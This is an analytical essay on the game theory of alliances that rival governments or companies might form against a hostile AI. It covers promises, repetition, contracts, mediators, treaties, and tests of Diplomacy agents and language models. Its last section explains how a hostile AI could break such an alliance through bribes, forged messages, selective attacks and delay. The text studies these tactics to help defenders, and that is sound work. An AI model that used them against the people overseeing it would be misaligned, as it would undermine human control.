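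France's promise to keep its alliance with Germany fails both tests. France does better by attacking whether or not Germany believes the promise, and it wants Germany to leave the border open whatever France plans to do. A loyal France and a treacherous one would send the same message, so Germany learns nothing from it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that free messages carry no information in its model of conflict, where every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Extra rounds of talk don't help, but messages become partly informative if their cost differs even slightly between trustworthy and untrustworthy senders.

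A player may want to keep a promise if others believe it, but also want them to believe it when planning to break it. Farrell and Rabin discuss an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who promises to hunt stag will want to do so if the other believes it. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would also like the other to hunt stag, since that raises the payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin find his argument plausible but suspect that talking would help a good deal in practice. The three rivals would be in a similar position if A could build up its own defences while the AI was busy fighting B and C, because A would then want B and C to fight even if it planned to stay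 out.

Talk can also carry rough information between allies who agree on most things but not everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed this, and showed that talk carries more information when the two sides want more similar things. Suppose that an ally's need for reinforcements is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its partner wants to send exactly what the ally needs, but the ally wants 0.1 more. The partner can't trust an exact figure, because the ally would inflate it. But the ally can still credibly say "small" for a need below 0.3 and "large" for anything above. The partner then sends 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An ally that needs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "small". If allies always wanted at least 0.25 more than they needed, they would all say "large" and the message would be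 useless.

Two players may miss out on a good plan if one can't believe the other's promise. In *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, Scott Alexander describes an opening called the Key Lepanto. Italy announces an alliance with Austria, then appears to betray it by marching deep into Austrian territory. Turkey relaxes, and Italy and Austria attack it together from Italy's new position. But once Italy's army is inside Austria, Italy may do better to keep what it has taken. Austria knows this and very often refuses, even though the plan could benefit both of them.

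### How repetition can enforce a promise

France and Germany have more reason to keep their word if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each cooperates until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Let δ be the value to a player now of a point in the next round. A δ of 0.9 may mean a 90% chance of another round.

If both keep the alliance forever, each gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). A player who attacks gets T now and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the alliance is at least as good when

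δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An attack gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round. At a weight of 0.5, all later rounds together count as much as one round now, so the gain and loss are equal.

This calculation assumes that each player sees what the other did, that the payoffs stay the same, and that there is no known last round. With a known last round, both would attack in it because nothing would follow. In the round before, they would then have no future cooperation to lose, so they would attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), found less opportunism in games with an uncertain end than in games of fixed length.

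To keep cooperating, a patient player must also think it likely enough that the other player is patient, that the other player thinks the same of it, and so on (*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, 2010).

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with more than 2,400 participants. By their seventh repeated game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when the weight on future payoffs was too low to sustain cooperation. That rose to 49% when the weight was high enough, which still left about half of the players not cooperating.

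One reason is that the threshold takes the partner's goodwill for granted. It doesn't depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with someone who attacks. Suppose France thinks that Germany will follow the strategy above with some probability and will otherwise attack every time. The weight France needs before it will cooperate then depends on how much a betrayal would hurt:

| France's confidence in Germany | S = 0 | S = −5 |
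|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An ally that exposes itself to a hostile AI by trusting a partner may have a very low S. It would then need much more confidence, or a much longer future, than the simple threshold implies.

Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether talking removes this doubt. In the experiment, 132 students played with payoffs of T = 100, R = 90 and P = 80, and a 75% chance of another round. S, the payoff for being betrayed, was 70 for some students and 0 for others, and some pairs could chat for a minute before they began. Chatting raised cooperation at both values of S. But by the last game, students cooperated less when S was 0 than when it was 70, even if they had chatted. Many of the chats were about risk and trust, and Andres suggests that people who have talked are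 typically about 75% confident in each other. These results support Farrell and Rabin's guess that talk can help even when an untrustworthy player would say the same things.

Andres allowed chat only before the first round so that students could not apologise for a betrayal and start again. Diplomacy players can apologise and make new plans, which weakens the threat to end cooperation forever. In an exchange quoted in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Turkey admitted that it had betrayed Russia and proposed a new joint plan. Russia's next orders followed the plan, and Turkey supported its attack on Moscow.

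### When the enemy is about to fall

An alliance against a common enemy also has a shorter future than its members. Suppose the enemy falls with probability h each round, after which the allies no longer need each other. The alliance reaches another round only if the enemy survives, so the effective weight on that round is δ(1 − h). If δ is 0.9 and h is 0.5, the effective weight is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. Attacking an ally still gains 2 points now, but the expected loss is only about 1.6. The threat to end cooperation no longer deters an attack, so the alliance breaks before the enemy is beaten.

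A rise in the enemy's chance of falling can endanger the alliance. With δ = 0.9, the alliance can survive as long as that chance is no more than about 44% a round. If each ally is only 75% confident in the other and S is −5, the limit drops to about 26%.

An alliance is even harder to sustain when the allies know in advance when the war will turn. If both know that h will jump to 0.5 in round six, and expect the alliance to end then, they have no future cooperation to protect in round five, and therefore none in any earlier round. This reasoning works backward from a known date, so it doesn't apply to allies who cannot predict the turning point.

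The result depends on two more assumptions: that attacking an ally doesn't help the enemy survive, and that an ally's position after the enemy falls doesn't depend on whether it kept its word. Suppose instead that the enemy can fall only while the allies work together, and that a betrayal lets it survive permanently. With δ = 0.9, endless fighting between the former allies is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, to each, so a betrayal is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14. If victory is worth W to each ally, the value V of keeping the alliance satisfies V = 3 + 0.9(0.5V + 0.5W). V reaches 14 when W is about 10.4.

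So even with h = 0.5, the alliance holds if victory is worth slightly more than living with both the enemy and a hostile neighbour. Victory over a dangerous AI would easily be worth that much. The risk comes when one ally believes it can defeat the AI alone, because betrayal then no longer puts victory in doubt.

### Reputation, revenge and excuses

Players who will meet again in other games stand to lose more than the current alliance if they break a promise. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that cooperation in large groups depends on who meets whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A broken promise can harm a player's reputation only if later partners hear about it and can respond.

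Alexander's Diplomacy essay describes how he tried to build a reputation for revenge. He was playing Italy when Turkey betrayed him. In response, he moved his forces away from the German border and invited Germany, Turkey's biggest rival, to take his territory. He used his remaining forces to support German attacks on Turkey. Austria joined in, and Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third. This also ruined Alexander's own game, but he expected Turkey and everyone else to hesitate before betraying him again.

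Revenge can deter betrayal, but the avenger gives up something to inflict it. If a betrayal gains a player 2 points and revenge would take 6 from that player, a one-in-three chance of revenge is enough to cancel the gain. The player must know of the threat beforehand, though. Alexander's revenge came too late to prevent Turkey's betrayal, and he reports only what he expected in later games, not what happened in them. His method, handing the game to the strongest player, would also be disastrous in an alliance against a hostile AI because it would help the AI win.

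Punishing every small breach would destroy many useful alliances, but ignoring breaches would invite more. Alexander exploited this problem when he took Yemen, which he had promised to Turkey. Another player, India, had just moved towards it. Alexander told Turkey that he still respected their agreement but had to occupy Yemen because Turkey was too weak to keep India out. The excuse let Turkey treat the breach as a one-time exception and overlook it for the time being without seeming to permit more breaches.

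A player's own convictions can also make a promise believable. In the same game, Alexander asked India's player, a friend he knew to be religious, to swear in God's name not to attack. The friend swore, and both moved their forces away from their shared border. Alexander planned to seek him out as an ally in future, so the friend also stood to gain from a reputation for keeping oaths. One commenter doubted that such an oath should count, because God would know it was only part of a game.

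Even a player who sometimes cheats can be worth allying with. Another commenter on the essay suggested announcing that he would keep his agreements in about 70% of games, though he had hardly tested the idea. If the only doubt about two of the three rivals is whether one of them will keep his promise to join, the third gains by joining whenever that promise is more than 25% likely to hold.

### Group identity as a focal point

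When several alliances are possible, players need a way to settle on one. One way is a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for people to expect one another to make it. Alexander gives the example of a lifeboat whose passengers must decide whom to eat. If everyone names a different victim, nobody gets a majority. But if eight of the nine passengers are blond and one is a brunette, the blonds can expect one another to name the brunette, even if none of them was prejudiced beforehand.

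He saw something similar in a Diplomacy game he moderated. Five of the seven players were visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI, and one of them proposed an alliance against the two outsiders. Any five players could have allied against the other two, but someone who proposed an arbitrary group risked being left out of a rival one. Despite a few defections, the fellows eliminated both outsiders early.

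The player who organised the alliance gave another explanation in the comments. He said he had cared more about showing that he could get the fellows to cooperate than about winning. The game also ended before the fellows had to turn on one another. It is therefore weak evidence that a shared identity can hold self-interested players together, though it shows how such an identity can help them find one another. A hostile AI is an even more obvious outsider, but once it is gone, the winners may split over the next most obvious difference among them.

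### Whether grudges belong in the game

Some players objected to Alexander's methods. One, who had played a few dozen games in college, said his group would have considered an enforceable outside deal to be cheating. They also didn't carry grudges from one game to the next, because it seemed wrong. Another commenter argued that if outside resources were allowed, players could simply pay one another to cooperate. A third accepted taking revenge for the sake of reputation but noted that once one player does it, everyone has to.

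They argue that these practices change the game. If betraying Germany today would cost France 3 points in later games, T falls from 5 to 2, which is less than R. France would then do worse by attacking a loyal Germany than by cooperating, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. A reliable partnership does not always benefit its members, however. One commenter pointed out that if two players are known to have an unbreakable alliance, the others should destroy them first in every later game. Others replied that Alexander's games were online and normally had different opponents each time.

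The objection affects what we can learn from such games, because an alliance between friends may survive more because of their friendship than because of the rules. Governments and companies have no boundary like the one between a game and the rest of life, so one that betrays a partner in one matter can suffer for it in another. But they can't count on this to prevent betrayal if defeating the AI would leave one of them too strong to punish.

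### Programs that punish broken promises

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind measured what punishment could achieve within a single game of Diplomacy. They started with programs that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by trial and error. They added two ways for the programs to make agreements about the next turn.

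Under one set of rules, each program could offer peace to any other. If both offered it, neither could attack the other's territory or help anyone else attack it. Under the other set of rules, a program proposed a plan with complete orders for itself and a partner. Each program then chose one of the plans it had proposed or received, and two programs had a deal if they chose the same plan.

A program judged an agreement by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each side's chance of winning. For complete plans, it looked for the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, a method known as the Nash bargaining solution. A plan that raised their chances by 4 and 1 percentage points would score 4, while one that raised them by 3 and 2 would score 6. The program also accounted for deals either side might make with someone else.

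While agreements were binding, the negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not communicate. Once agreements were no longer binding, some programs, called "deviators", could break them. The simplest deviators ignored whatever they had agreed to. A more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would keep the agreement, looked for the best way to exploit that, and won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

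The researchers tried two defences. Some programs stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage. Others spent the rest of the game giving equal weight to raising their own chance of winning and lowering the offender's. When these sanctioning programs were the majority, they won more often than the deviators.

A deviator tuned to play against six sanctioning programs kept its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the others' ability to retaliate was small enough.

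| | Peace agreements | Complete joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreements kept by the tuned deviator** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Average turn of its first breach** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| **Games it won after a breach** | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| **Its overall advantage in wins over a sanctioning program** | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment made the deviator almost completely honest, but its rare breaches came when they mattered most. This fits the calculation for a falling enemy, in which betrayal becomes more attractive as the alliance nears its end. An alliance against an AI could likewise fail at the end even if its members had kept nearly all their promises.

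Punishing traitors also hurts the punishers' own results, so they may do better to stop, or to start breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning programs was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games or a reputation system may also be needed. The game had no hostile player, so these programs never had to balance punishing a traitor against fighting a common threat.

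Later researchers have extended both the agreements and the tests of honesty. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent proposes its own plan and then decides whether to commit, rather than bargaining in pairs. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) measures broken promises in 24 games between people and Cicero, a program that negotiates in ordinary language. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models with repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiate their own contracts.

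Punishment has worked less well with language models than with DeepMind's programs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models tended to punish the most conspicuous contributor, even before anyone had a record to judge. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents discussed rules for their group. In 30 trials, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another, leaving any penalties to an overseer or the simulation itself.

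Sanctions also work only if the target cares about them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. By contrast, DeepMind's tuned deviator became honest because it was trying to win and punishment made winning less likely.

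## Binding agreements and other changes to the rules

DeepMind's tuned deviator kept nearly all its agreements and broke the rest when it stood to gain most. The other programs could punish it only afterwards, and doing so hurt them too. A designer can try to prevent this by changing the rules so that players either cannot break an agreement or gain nothing by breaking it.

### Contracts between learning programs

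Hughes and colleagues found that players who try to ally in symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players often face an alliance dilemma, in which greed or fear keeps them from cooperating. Standard learning programs, which do very well in two-player zero-sum games, failed to form alliances.

In a game called Matching, two players who work together can win half the prize each, yet two programs that learned independently ended up with a third each. A simpler game with the same payoffs shows how this can happen. Three players have one token each, which they can give to another player or destroy. Whoever ends up with the most tokens wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. Suppose C destroys its token. If A and B swap tokens, they get 1/2 each. If A gives its token to B and B destroys its own, B wins the whole prize. If both destroy their tokens, all three tie with none and get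 1/3 each.

For A and B, T is 1, R is 1/2, P is 1/3 and S is 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A program that learns by trial and error comes to destroy its token, because it does better that way whatever its partner does. Two such programs therefore end up with 1/3 each.

Hughes and colleagues let programs offer one another contracts that specified what each side would do. Once two programs agreed to a contract, both had to carry it out. In a simple model of economic competition, programs with contracts outperformed programs without them. A later version let programs break contracts but punished them for it, which suits longer games.

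In the token game, a contract to swap raises A and B from 1/3 to 1/2 each by taking C's third. The allies want this if C is a hostile AI. But if C is another ally and the three are dividing the spoils, the same contract lets A and B take C's share. C can't respond by offering B a better deal, because B has already signed. Binding contracts therefore end the haggling over spoils, but they also give each player a reason to sign with someone before the others do.

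Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, identified a limit of contracts that only specify actions. In one of their test games, players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so no player would bind itself to do it. Their contracts transfer rewards between players instead. An apple eater can offer another player some of its reward for each piece of rubbish removed, and any player can veto the offer. After signing, players can still act as they like, but the contract changes the rewards for their actions.

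They proved that contracts of this kind lead self-interested players to the highest possible total reward, provided that everyone can observe the whole game and the contracts can be detailed enough. In a zero-sum game, this doesn't benefit the players as a whole, because their total reward is fixed. The contract has to leave out the hostile player, which would otherwise veto it.

The proof also requires that only one player can propose a contract, as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If two or more can propose, the players may fall short of the best total. However, a sole proposer takes the entire gain. In the opening example, where three rivals must all fight to defeat an AI and win 12 points, A could offer B and C just over 1 point each and keep almost 10. B and C would receive barely more than they lose by fighting, but they would get nothing without the alliance.

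When Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight programs, contracts worked well even in complicated games. In the three hardest games, their method almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run every player. But the game made the transfers that the contracts required, so no program could withhold them.

### Joining and complying

A designer without that power has to make it worthwhile for every player both to join the agreement (the participation constraint) and to keep it (the compliance constraint). If players have private information, the designer must also make telling the truth at least as good for them as lying.

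France and Germany meet only the first constraint. Each gets 3 if both keep their alliance and 1 if both attack, so both want an agreement. But a player who attacks a loyal partner gets 5, so the temptation to cheat, T − R, is 2.

Suppose that each hands a deposit to an outside party, who returns it at the end of the war unless that player has attacked its ally:

| Deposit | Payoff from attacking a loyal partner (keeping the alliance pays 3) | Payoff from attacking a partner who attacks (keeping the alliance pays 0) | Result |
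|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | 1 | Both attack |
| **1.5** | 3.5 | −0.5 | Each wants to attack only if the other does not |
| **2.5** | 2.5 | −1.5 | Both keep the alliance |

A deposit larger than 2 solves the problem. A deposit of 1.5 is too small and turns the prisoner's dilemma into the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. France might then attack, believing that Germany won't dare to respond.

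The holder could give a forfeited deposit to the victim instead of keeping it. Christoffersen and colleagues use such a fine in a prisoner's dilemma where T − R is 1. A defector pays the other player 1.5, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. With a deposit of 2.5, a betrayed France would get 2.5 instead of 0, so it would have less to fear from trusting Germany. But it would also have a reason to provoke an attack or accuse Germany falsely.

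The holder needs to know who broke the agreement. If it catches 80% of attackers but wrongly takes the deposits of 10% of loyal allies, attacking raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 70 percentage points. The deposit must then be larger than 2/0.7, or about 2.9. If the holder catches only 15% of attackers and still takes the deposits of 10% of loyal allies, the difference is five points, and the deposit must be larger than 40. A loyal ally would then lose at least 4 on average through the holder's mistakes, so no deposit can both deter attacks and leave loyal allies better off than they would be without an agreement.

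The holder does not have to watch everything, however. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can work from results alone if the results reveal who deviated. In Diplomacy, the board shows after each turn who has attacked whom, so a referee could enforce a border agreement without hearing private conversations. A secret deal between one ally and a hostile AI might not be visible in the results until it was too late.

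Neither ally can safely hold the deposits. If France held Germany's, it could attack and keep the money, which would raise its temptation from 5 to 7.5. The deposit must also be worth something to the player when it decides whether to cheat. An ally that expects the AI to win and to seize or destroy everything expects to lose its deposit either way, so the deposit gives it no reason to stay.

Deposits can protect a division of the spoils too. In the opening example, each rival is due 4 of the 12 points, and A and B could take C's share. If each of them would forfeit a deposit of 2.5 points for doing so, they would lose 5 points between them to gain 4, so at least one would end up worse off however they divided the gain. But the holder now has all three rivals' deposits, 7.5 points in total. If A and B can rob the holder as well as C, the deposits only increase what they can take.

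### Paying an ally to help

A side payment can make cooperation worthwhile for a player who would otherwise gain nothing from it. In an example from *CoopEval*, one player can either help a partner, which gives the partner 10 and itself nothing, or choose an action that gives itself 1. Without a payment, it chooses the 1. If the partner commits to paying 5 for help, the player helps and both end up with 5.

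Such payments matter most when the players have very different amounts at stake. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. Each moment of delay reduces the ambulance's payoff by 100 and each car's by 1. The cars won't give way unless they are paid, and the ambulance can easily afford to pay them. A large ally with much to lose from an AI's victory could likewise pay a small one to join the defence.

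A promise to pay for help has to bind before the partner acts. Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with "gifting", in which players can give away some of their reward at any time but make no promise to do so. Earlier research proved that gifting cannot change a game's equilibria, because a player who has already received help has no selfish reason to pay for it, and its partner knows this. *CoopEval* cites a proof that one-sided commitments to pay do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For this reason, some later designs require each player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

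Payment also works only if the players can exchange something they both value. Money may be useless to a government that expects to be destroyed for helping. If the small ally hides how much it fears the AI, the large one may pay far too much, or refuse a deal that would have benefited both.

### Mediators who keep secrets

When rivals don't know each other's strength, each has a reason to exaggerate its own. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked whether a mediator who cannot enforce a settlement can still help, and compared such a mediator with an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides.

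Two players are dividing a prize worth 1. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If they fight, part of the prize is lost. Suppose, for illustration, that each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a fight leaves 0.7 of the prize. A strong player wins all 0.7 against a weak one, and equally matched players expect 0.35 each. A strong player therefore expects 0.525 from fighting, so it would refuse an equal split.

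Solving the model's equations for these numbers gives the arbitrator's best policy. The arbitrator orders an equal split if both players report being weak, and gives the strong player 0.625 if only one reports being strong. If both report being strong, the arbitrator orders an equal split half the time and lets them fight the other half. The risk of a fight removes a weak player's incentive to claim to be strong. It expects 0.4375 whether it lies or tells the truth, because the larger share it would get against a weak opponent is offset by the risk of fighting a strong one. Fights happen 12.5% of the time.

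A mediator cannot simply propose the 0.625. A strong player who learned from the offer that its opponent was weak would fight for 0.7. The mediator instead meets each side in private and varies its proposals:

| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| **Both weak** | Proposes an equal split |
| **One strong, one weak** | Proposes 0.7 for the strong player 62.5% of the time, and an equal split otherwise |
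| **Both strong** | Proposes an equal split half the time, and quits otherwise |

A strong player offered 0.7 has no reason to fight. If it is offered half, it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given how often the mediator makes that offer in each case, the opponent is about 43% likely to be weak, so fighting is worth 0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 0.35, or about 0.5, and the strong player can do no better than accept. Its average share against a weak opponent is still 0.625, and fights again happen 12.5% of the time. The mediator therefore does as well as the arbitrator, even though it controls only what each side knows.

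If the players revealed their strengths to each other directly, every strong player would demand 0.7 from a weak one. Weak players would then have more reason to claim to be strong, so two strong players would have to fight 80% of the time instead of 50% to keep weak players honest. The overall rate of fighting would rise to 20%.

This method needs a mediator who can keep secrets and who will quit when the plan calls for it. Quitting is hard for anyone who wants peace, especially while a hostile AI is waiting to exploit a quarrel. But if the mediator never quit, weak players could exaggerate their strength without risk. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a commitment to quit, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

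The same model suggests that allies need this kind of mediator least when the AI is most dangerous. If a fight between them would destroy at least half of what they were dividing, even a strong player certain to win could not expect to get more than half by fighting, so everyone would accept an equal split. Once the AI has been defeated and a fight would destroy less, a strong player may again reject an equal split.

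*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory with people. A computer mediated using rules the participants knew exactly. They were more honest with the computer than with one another, especially in admitting weakness, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often than people who talked directly.

One reason is that the best plan leaves a strong player indifferent between accepting half and fighting. In the example above, if 10% of weak players claim to be strong, an offer of half is slightly more likely to come from a weak opponent. Fighting is then worth about 0.503 instead of 0.5, so a purely self-interested strong player should reject every equal split. The participants did not react that sharply, but they rejected enough proposals to cancel the benefit of greater honesty. Individual players lost little through their mistakes (two-thirds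 of the weaker players lost no more than 5% of what they could have earned), but together the mistakes caused many more fights.

Casella and colleagues also point out that the theory depends on what the players hide. In a similar model where each side hides how much a war would cost it, rather than how likely it is to win, a mediator does no better than direct talks. Rival governments facing an AI would probably hide both.

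### Treaties that need enough members

A treaty can reduce free riding by taking effect only if enough players join. Suppose five players can each contribute to a common defence. A contributor gives up 3.2, and each contribution is worth 1 to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributed alone would lose 2.2, so nobody does. If all five contribute, each gains 1.8.

Now suppose some players sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. Three signatories won't contribute, because each contribution is worth only 3 to them together, but four will, and each gains 0.8. If all five players have signed, one can leave and gain 4 instead of 1.8, since the other four will keep contributing. If only four have signed, none of them wants to leave, because the remaining three would stop contributing. The treaty therefore ends up with four members, and the fifth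 player free rides.

With 20 players and the same costs, the treaty still has only four members. Each member gains 0.8, though every player would gain 16.8 if all cooperated. Scott Barrett found the same pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

A clause requiring all five players to join removes the temptation to free ride, because one refusal reduces everyone's gain from 1.8 to 0. It also removes the fear of contributing alone, since a player who signs contributes nothing unless the others sign too.

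But the other four might not stick to the clause if one player refuses to sign, because they can still gain 0.8 each by making a new treaty among themselves. The player who refused would then get 4. A player who expects this has good reason to refuse, so the clause works only if the others cannot easily replace it. A dangerous AI would put them under great pressure to replace it.

Requiring everyone to join also gives each player a veto. A player could demand a payment for signing, and an AI would need to win over only one of the five to stop the treaty. If only four members were required, the AI would have to win over two, but the fifth player could free ride. The designer would also need to know how many members are enough, and that kind of uncertainty caused cooperation to collapse in the poker-chip experiments.

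Even when every government a treaty needs has joined, any of them can contribute less than its promised share once the treaty takes effect. Preventing that requires deposits or some other penalty.

### Tests on language models

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, tested several of these ideas on six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models, each told to maximise its own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In one, three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. In another, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner who may keep the returns. In the third, two sellers can each profit by slightly undercutting the other.

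The models could design their own contracts and mediators, then vote on which to use. A mediator in this study can move on behalf of players who delegate to it, under rules that all players know beforehand. For France and Germany, a mediator might keep the alliance if both delegate, and attack on behalf of one that delegates alone. If Germany delegates, France gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by attacking. If Germany attacks, France gets 1 either way. France therefore loses nothing by delegating, but it has to give the mediator control of its army.

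The results below are on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more points became more common.

| Change to the game | Average result | Result after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners, with their past moves shown** | 32% | Not measured |
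| **New partners, with their earlier partners' records too** | 23% | Not measured |
| **Mediator who moves for the players** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts with payments** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts produced the largest average gain, but it was unevenly shared. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. Payments can push one player above 100% at another's expense. In an alliance, a less capable negotiator could sign a contract that helps defeat the AI and still end the war much weaker than its partners.

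*CoopEval* excluded arrangements that only let players talk or receive recommendations, because defecting remains the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever anyone recommends. But recommendations worked best in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,535 scenarios about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation, each structured as a simple two-player game. Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. The researchers then tried five changes on six of the models, which had averaged 62%. Recommendations from a trusted mediator raised that average by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by three.

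The changes only added text to the scenario. In the mediator version, the text said that a respected, independent expert had recommended an action, always the one that led to a good joint outcome, and the payoffs stayed the same. The 31-point gain therefore shows how readily the models took advice, not that a mediator had made cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection about 91% of the time.

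The small gain from contracts has a similar explanation. A real contract would have bound both parties, but the added text said only that the other party had bound itself to cooperate. Such a promise reduces fear but not greed. In scenarios based on Chicken, each model read that the other was bound to give way, so it often pressed ahead. Both sides pressed ahead in 38% of cases, up from 6% without the contract.

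These tests offer little evidence that contracts would hold rivals together without an enforcer. In *CoopEval*, the software made every payment and carried out every mediator's move, so a model could refuse a contract but could not break one. Repeated play was the most successful arrangement that relied only on the players, and it weakens when the common enemy is about to fall. The results are more encouraging for AI agents that trade on a platform whose operator can freeze their accounts. They also show that selfish models can often design a good agreement when they know someone will enforce it.

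For governments and large AI companies, that enforcer would have to be a party they could not overpower. Suppose that, after the AI's defeat, A and B try to take the share of the spoils they promised C. Together they have a strength of 8 against C's 4, so an enforcer siding with C needs a strength of more than 4 to outweigh them. That would make it stronger than any one of the three rivals, and the rivals would need some reason to believe it would not take the spoils for itself.

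## How a hostile player can split an alliance

In the Lotto model, the enemy could only move its forces from one ally's front to the other's. A capable AI could also bargain with the allies one at a time, attack some and spare others, spread false information, or wait. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) studies a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an outsider loses if the players cooperate. The outsider can sabotage the players' communication, bribe them or penalize them.

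### What it costs to buy an ally

Suppose each of three allies gets 6 if their alliance against the AI holds. If the alliance falls, an ally that stayed loyal gets 1. An ally that leaves gets only the AI's bribe, whatever happens to the others.

If the alliance needs all three members, the AI has to bribe only one. A will leave for just over 6 even if it is sure that B and C are loyal, so the AI can break an alliance worth 18 for about a third of that. B and C lose 5 each and get no compensation. Together they could pay A up to 10 to stay, which would force the AI to offer more than 16. But they would have to learn of the bribe in time, and each would prefer the other to pay.

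If any two allies can hold out, the AI has to get two of them to leave. After the first leaves, the alliance can't hold out without the second, which still loses 6 by leaving, so the AI has to pay about 12 in total.

But if each ally expects the other two to leave, staying loyal is worth only 1. The AI can then offer just over 1 to all three, and they will all go for a total of about 3. Between these extremes, an ally's price depends on how likely it thinks each of the others is to leave:

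| Chance that each other ally leaves | Price of an ally if the alliance needs all three | Price of an ally if any two can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Rumours, selective attacks and delay

False information moves the allies down this table. If any two allies can hold out, a forged message that raises an ally's suspicion of each partner from 10% to 90% lowers the smallest offer that would make it defect from 5.95 to 1.95. The partners' denials would do little to reassure it, because they would deny the message even if it were true. If the hostile player also cut the allies' communications, the partners couldn't offer better evidence.

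A selective attack can use up the alliance's spare strength. Suppose any two of the three allies can hold out, so the AI needs two bribes of 6 to break the alliance. If it knocks out C, the alliance needs both A and B, and one bribe is enough. The AI can also threaten to single out anyone who is still loyal when the alliance falls. If this threat lowers a loyal ally's payoff from 1 to −4, allies who expect to be deserted will leave without a bribe.

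Delay has a similar effect if the AI is growing, because two allies who are enough today may be too few next year. Delay also makes staying in the alliance less worthwhile. If staying mobilised reduces each ally's payoff by 0.5 a month and they expect to wait eight more months, staying is worth 2 instead of 6. The AI could cause such a delay by making an insincere offer of peace talks.

### Offers that depend on one another

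*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) models one party that makes separate deals with many others, where each deal affects those outside it. In one application, a monopolist pays customers to sign contracts not to buy from a rival. The rival is less likely to enter the market when fewer customers are free to buy from it, so each customer who signs makes refusing less valuable to the rest. When everyone can see the offers, the monopolist profits from this effect and may get more signatures than would be best for everyone together.

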